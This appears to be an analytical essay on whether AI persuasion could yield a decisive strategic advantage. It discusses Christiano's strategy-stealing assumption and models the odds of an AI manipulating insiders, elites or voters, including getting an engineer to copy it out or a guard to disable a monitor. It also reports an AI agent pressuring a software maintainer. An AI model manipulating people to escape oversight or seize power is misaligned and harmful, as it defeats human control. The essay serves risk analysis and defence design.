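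The term "strategy-stealing" comes from game theory proofs that the second player in certain games can't have a guaranteed win, because the first player could have used the same strategy. One commenter mocked the strategy-stealing assumption by describing a gunfight in which a slow gunman plans to copy a fast one and dies before he can draw. Nobody has to watch the AI and copy it, though, and another commenter replied that the assumption only requires an equally good strategy to exist. The gunfight still illustrates a real gap, because if the best strategy is a surprise attack that ends the contest, the victims lose even though they could have attacked first.

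Without such an attack, a better persuader needs a very large lead to gain a decisive advantage. Suppose influence is divided in proportion to resources multiplied by effectiveness. An AI that starts with 1% of resources and is three times as effective as each human group gets about 3% of the influence. If it is ten times as effective, it gets about 9%, and it needs to be 99 times as effective to reach half. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI moved unaided people's attitudes between about 1.4 and 2.7 times as far as the various groups of humans did. Attitude change isn't the same as influence, but a lead of that size would not give an AI with 1% of resources most of the influence.

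An AI could also use the influence it gains to gain more. If its influence grew by 20% a year and everyone else's by 10%, its share of the total would take about 53 years to rise from 1% to 50%. Its opponents would have plenty of time to notice, unless the growth was much faster or the AI could hide it.

### Where the assumption fails

Christiano listed eleven ways the assumption could fail, and considered unsolved alignment the most important one. If people can build capable AIs but can't get them to share human goals, the 99 groups don't have 99 AIs working for them. A group whose AI pursues other goals is worse off than a group with a weaker AI, for the same reasons that an untrustworthy filter can be worse than none.

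If an aligned AI does whatever its user wants, an attacker can leave the AI alone and change what the user wants. An AI with a fixed goal doesn't have this weakness. People could protect themselves by talking to others only in tightly controlled settings, but they may not be willing to do so. Christiano thought people would be fairly happy to keep their distance from something physically dangerous, but would find it much harder to accept not talking to each other.

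The burden of defense is part of a wider problem, which is that people care about things other than influence over the distant future. Christiano gave the example of an AI that devotes all its resources to such influence while humans devote a tenth of theirs. The AI's share of influence could then rise from 1% to about 10%, even if it is no smarter than the humans.

He also worried about what he called asymmetric persuasion, meaning that some values may be easier to persuade people to adopt than others. Researchers who ask whether truth has an advantage over falsehood use the term differently. It might be easier to win people over to a simple ideology, such as making the universe as complex as possible, than to a subtle set of values. People with the simple ideology could then spread it by persuasion, and everyone else would have no equally good strategy to copy. He credited this point to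 Wei Dai and thought it mattered more than the weakness of individual users because it could cause trouble before AI became very powerful.

Christiano concluded that the assumption isn't strictly true but is close enough to be a useful default. Some readers of the same list thought it was mostly false, and they have the better case on manipulation. The assumption is most plausible for money because a dollar is worth the same to everyone. But an AI can persuade humans in ways that have no equivalent when humans try to change the AI's goals.

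### Strategies that people don't understand

Dai also objected that an unaligned AI might follow a long-term strategy that humans can't observe or understand. An aligned AI that takes its instructions from humans might then be unable to match it.

Christiano answered that the aligned AI would find the strategy by whatever procedure the unaligned AI had used, so it wouldn't need to observe the strategy. Dai asked how this could work, since the unaligned AI plans toward a definite goal, while the aligned one is only trying to satisfy its user. Christiano replied that the aligned AI could look for plans that are useful for many goals. If the user could see that other agents were gathering more valuable resources than her own AI, she would want her AI to do as they did.

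Dai responded with an example from chess. A player facing a superhuman program may know that her opponent is taking better positions, but she can't do anything about it except hand all her moves to a program of her own. Christiano had already said he wouldn't have much time to continue, and the exchange ended without agreement.

A political candidate would be in an equivalent position if her AI advised her to visit a particular town, drop one sentence from a speech and return a certain donor's call, but couldn't explain how these steps work together. She could insist on an explanation, but she would then give up any strategy too complicated to explain. If she follows the advice without one, she can't tell whether the AI is advising her brilliantly or betraying her.

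How much she loses by insisting on explanations depends on how much better the inexplicable strategies are. In chess they are far better. Barak and Edelman argue that they offer little advantage in business and politics, because chaos ruins elaborate plans before they succeed. If so, Dai's objection is less serious than it looks. But chaos disrupts short plans less, and many manipulations, such as getting an engineer's password within a few days, are short enough that they don't require long-range prediction.

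### Stopping the AI without copying it

Christiano also pointed out that a large coalition of humans doesn't have to copy anyone, because a majority can stop a minority from doing something bad. A government that discovers an AI manipulating its officials can cut off the AI's computers, freeze the accounts and cancel whatever the officials approved, even if the AI is better at manipulation. Drexler likewise thinks it would be hard for any AI to take control of the world, openly or by stealth, without provoking powerful actors to move against it first.

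This is probably the strongest reply to the takeover argument, because it works even if the AI is the best persuader. But the majority has to notice the problem, agree on what to do and still have the power to do it, and manipulation can undermine all three. One commenter under Grace's post mentioned the Italian mafia, which damages cooperation within the police. An AI could likewise keep its opponents quarrelling rather than try to win them over.

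The majority must also be a majority of power rather than of people. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano imagined that humans had delegated most of their work to 100 billion AI employees. If that went badly, the AIs might take over the machinery people would need to delegate the work to someone else. By then, he said, almost everyone doing anything in the world would be on the AIs' side, and together they could easily stop the humans. A rule that the majority wins would then favor the AIs.

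If an AI's opponents also have AI help, its lead in persuasion no longer implies that nobody can match or stop it, so the argument that it has a decisive strategic advantage fails as written. The AI could still take over if the defenders' own AIs are unaligned, or if it can do something irreversible before the majority reacts. How likely that is depends on how many people it has to persuade.

### Winning over one insider

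Some plans need only one person, such as an engineer who can copy the AI to an outside computer or a guard who can switch off a monitor. Suppose 100 key people each have the same chance p of giving in. If each person's decision is independent of the others', then:

chance of winning at least one = 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰

The table uses invented values of p.

| Each person's chance of giving in | Chance that at least one does |
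|---|---|
| 2% | 87% |
| 1% | 63% |
| 0.1% | About 10% |
| 0.1%, with a 5% chance that one shared flaw returns everyone to 2% | About 13% |

If each unaided person has a 2% risk of being manipulated, a defense that cuts that risk to 1% has a protection rate of 50%, but it lowers the AI's chance of success by only about 27%. To bring that chance down to 1%, defenders would have to cut each person's risk to about one in 10,000.

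The last row assumes that all 100 people use the same detector. In 95% of cases it works and the AI's chance is 9.5%. In the other 5% it fails for everyone and the chance is 87%. The weighted average is a little over 13%, which is about 40% higher than the risk if the detector were certain to work.

Real decisions wouldn't be fully independent. If the same message works on either everyone or no one, a 2% chance of persuading each person is also a 2% chance of persuading anyone, not the 87% that 100 independent attempts would give. People can also warn each other. If the third person the AI approaches reports it, the other 97 will be on their guard. But someone who has already given in can vouch for the AI to colleagues, which makes later attempts easier.

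An organization can also change how many people the AI needs to win over. Suppose it groups its 100 people into 50 pairs, and both members of a pair must approve anything dangerous. If nobody has AI help and each person has a 2% risk of giving in, the AI's chance of success falls from 87%, when one person is enough, to about 2%, when it needs a complete pair, again assuming independence. If a person who gives in can persuade her partner half the time, the chance rises to about 64%. The second person therefore has to judge the request for herself, preferably before hearing her colleague's opinion.

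In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that an AI agent had pressured the maintainer of an open-source software project, who refused to go along. We can't estimate from one refusal how likely the next person is to refuse, but the incident shows that an agent may pressure people outside the company that runs it.

A single insider is unlikely to give an AI control of the world. He might help it escape or give it more time, but it would still face everyone else. How much his help matters depends on whether they can undo it. They can change a stolen password in a minute, but may be unable to find every copy of an AI that has spread to computers around the world.

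### Winning over a small elite

To steer a government or a large company, an AI might have to win over ten of its 100 most important people. If each has an independent 2% chance of giving in, the chance that at least ten do is less than one in 10,000. Now suppose there is a 5% chance that their AI advisors share a serious flaw, which raises each person's chance of giving in to 20%. If the flaw exists, the AI will almost certainly win over at least ten, so its overall chance of success is about 5%. Because nearly all of the danger comes from the shared flaw, these people would gain more from using a variety of AI advisors than from slightly improving the one they all use.

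A small change can also decide a vote, because each person who changes sides adds to one side and subtracts from the other. If the AI's side is behind 60 to 40 in a body of 100 members, the AI only has to persuade 11 of the 60 to win 51 to 49.

In the discussion under Grace's post, Joshua Fox cited Cortés and Pizarro, who each conquered an empire of millions with a few hundred men. Others objected that the Spanish had a lot of help from holding rulers hostage, from spreading diseases to which they were immune, and from many local allies who wrongly expected to keep a privileged position afterwards. Kokotajlo replied that an AI would have allies too. He imagined a world war between human factions in which an AI advises one of them or manipulates events from behind the scenes, and somehow ends up in charge.

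In Kokotajlo's version, humans fight on the AI's behalf, so it doesn't have to outfight humanity itself. But the other factions would also have AI advisors, and they would have a strong incentive to tell the humans fighting for the first AI that it was really giving the orders. The Aztecs and Incas had no one comparable to warn their neighbors what an alliance with Spain would lead to. The comparison with the conquistadors is therefore much more worrying if one faction has a far better AI than if all factions have similar ones.

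Leaders may also give an AI power without being manipulated. One critic of scenarios like these argued that leaders would defer to a very capable AI on strategy because its advice was good, and that calling this persuasion was odd. An AI's power over leaders should therefore count as manipulation only if they would have rejected its advice after learning what it had hidden from them. The critic also asked what catastrophic thing an AI could convince leaders of that human advisors couldn't. The question is fair, because leaders with only human advisors have started disastrous wars.

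### Moving a mass public

Persuading millions of people is the route that AI persuasion experiments most resemble, and probably the hardest to turn into a decisive advantage. A campaign this large is difficult to hide. If an AI holds manipulative conversations with a million people and only one in 10,000 reports it, investigators will still have 100 reports. If the AI instead sends one clever message to an engineer, the engineer may be the only person who ever sees it.

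Opponents can also copy this strategy more easily than any other. Rival parties can use similar models on the same voters, and newspapers can use them to check what the voters were told. If persuasion works equally well for everyone, the rivals' efforts will partly cancel out, as campaign spending does now. But Christiano worries that some values are easier to sell than others. If voters are much more receptive to a simple and destructive ideology than to its alternatives, giving every party the same AI will help that ideology most.

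The effect of a single conversation mostly wears off within months, which also helps the defenders. A manipulator could avoid this problem by talking to people just before they vote, and a small shift is enough to decide a close election. But winning an election gives a party limited powers in one country for a few years. To turn that into world domination, the AI would also have to win over the officials, judges and generals who could stop the new government from exceeding its powers, and they would have more protection than the average voter.

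### Which baseline fits which route

When the AI needs to manipulate only one insider, the baseline should be the individuals with access, with the tools and rules they have when the message arrives. Researchers should estimate the chance that at least one of them takes the forbidden action after the AI has had time to practice. An average shift in attitude is the wrong measure because the AI can choose the person most likely to give in. If staff work without a detector, or turn it off because of false alarms, results from unaided people apply to them directly.

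Members of an elite have staff, rivals and, increasingly, AI advisors, so the baseline should be the whole group with all of these in place. A test would have to send related messages to many members at once and count how many give in together. Testing them one at a time would miss the shared weaknesses that create most of the danger.

For a mass public, the baseline is the actual population, in which some people have AI help and others don't. The baseline should also include rival campaigns and responders who have comparable AI, and the test should run for months.
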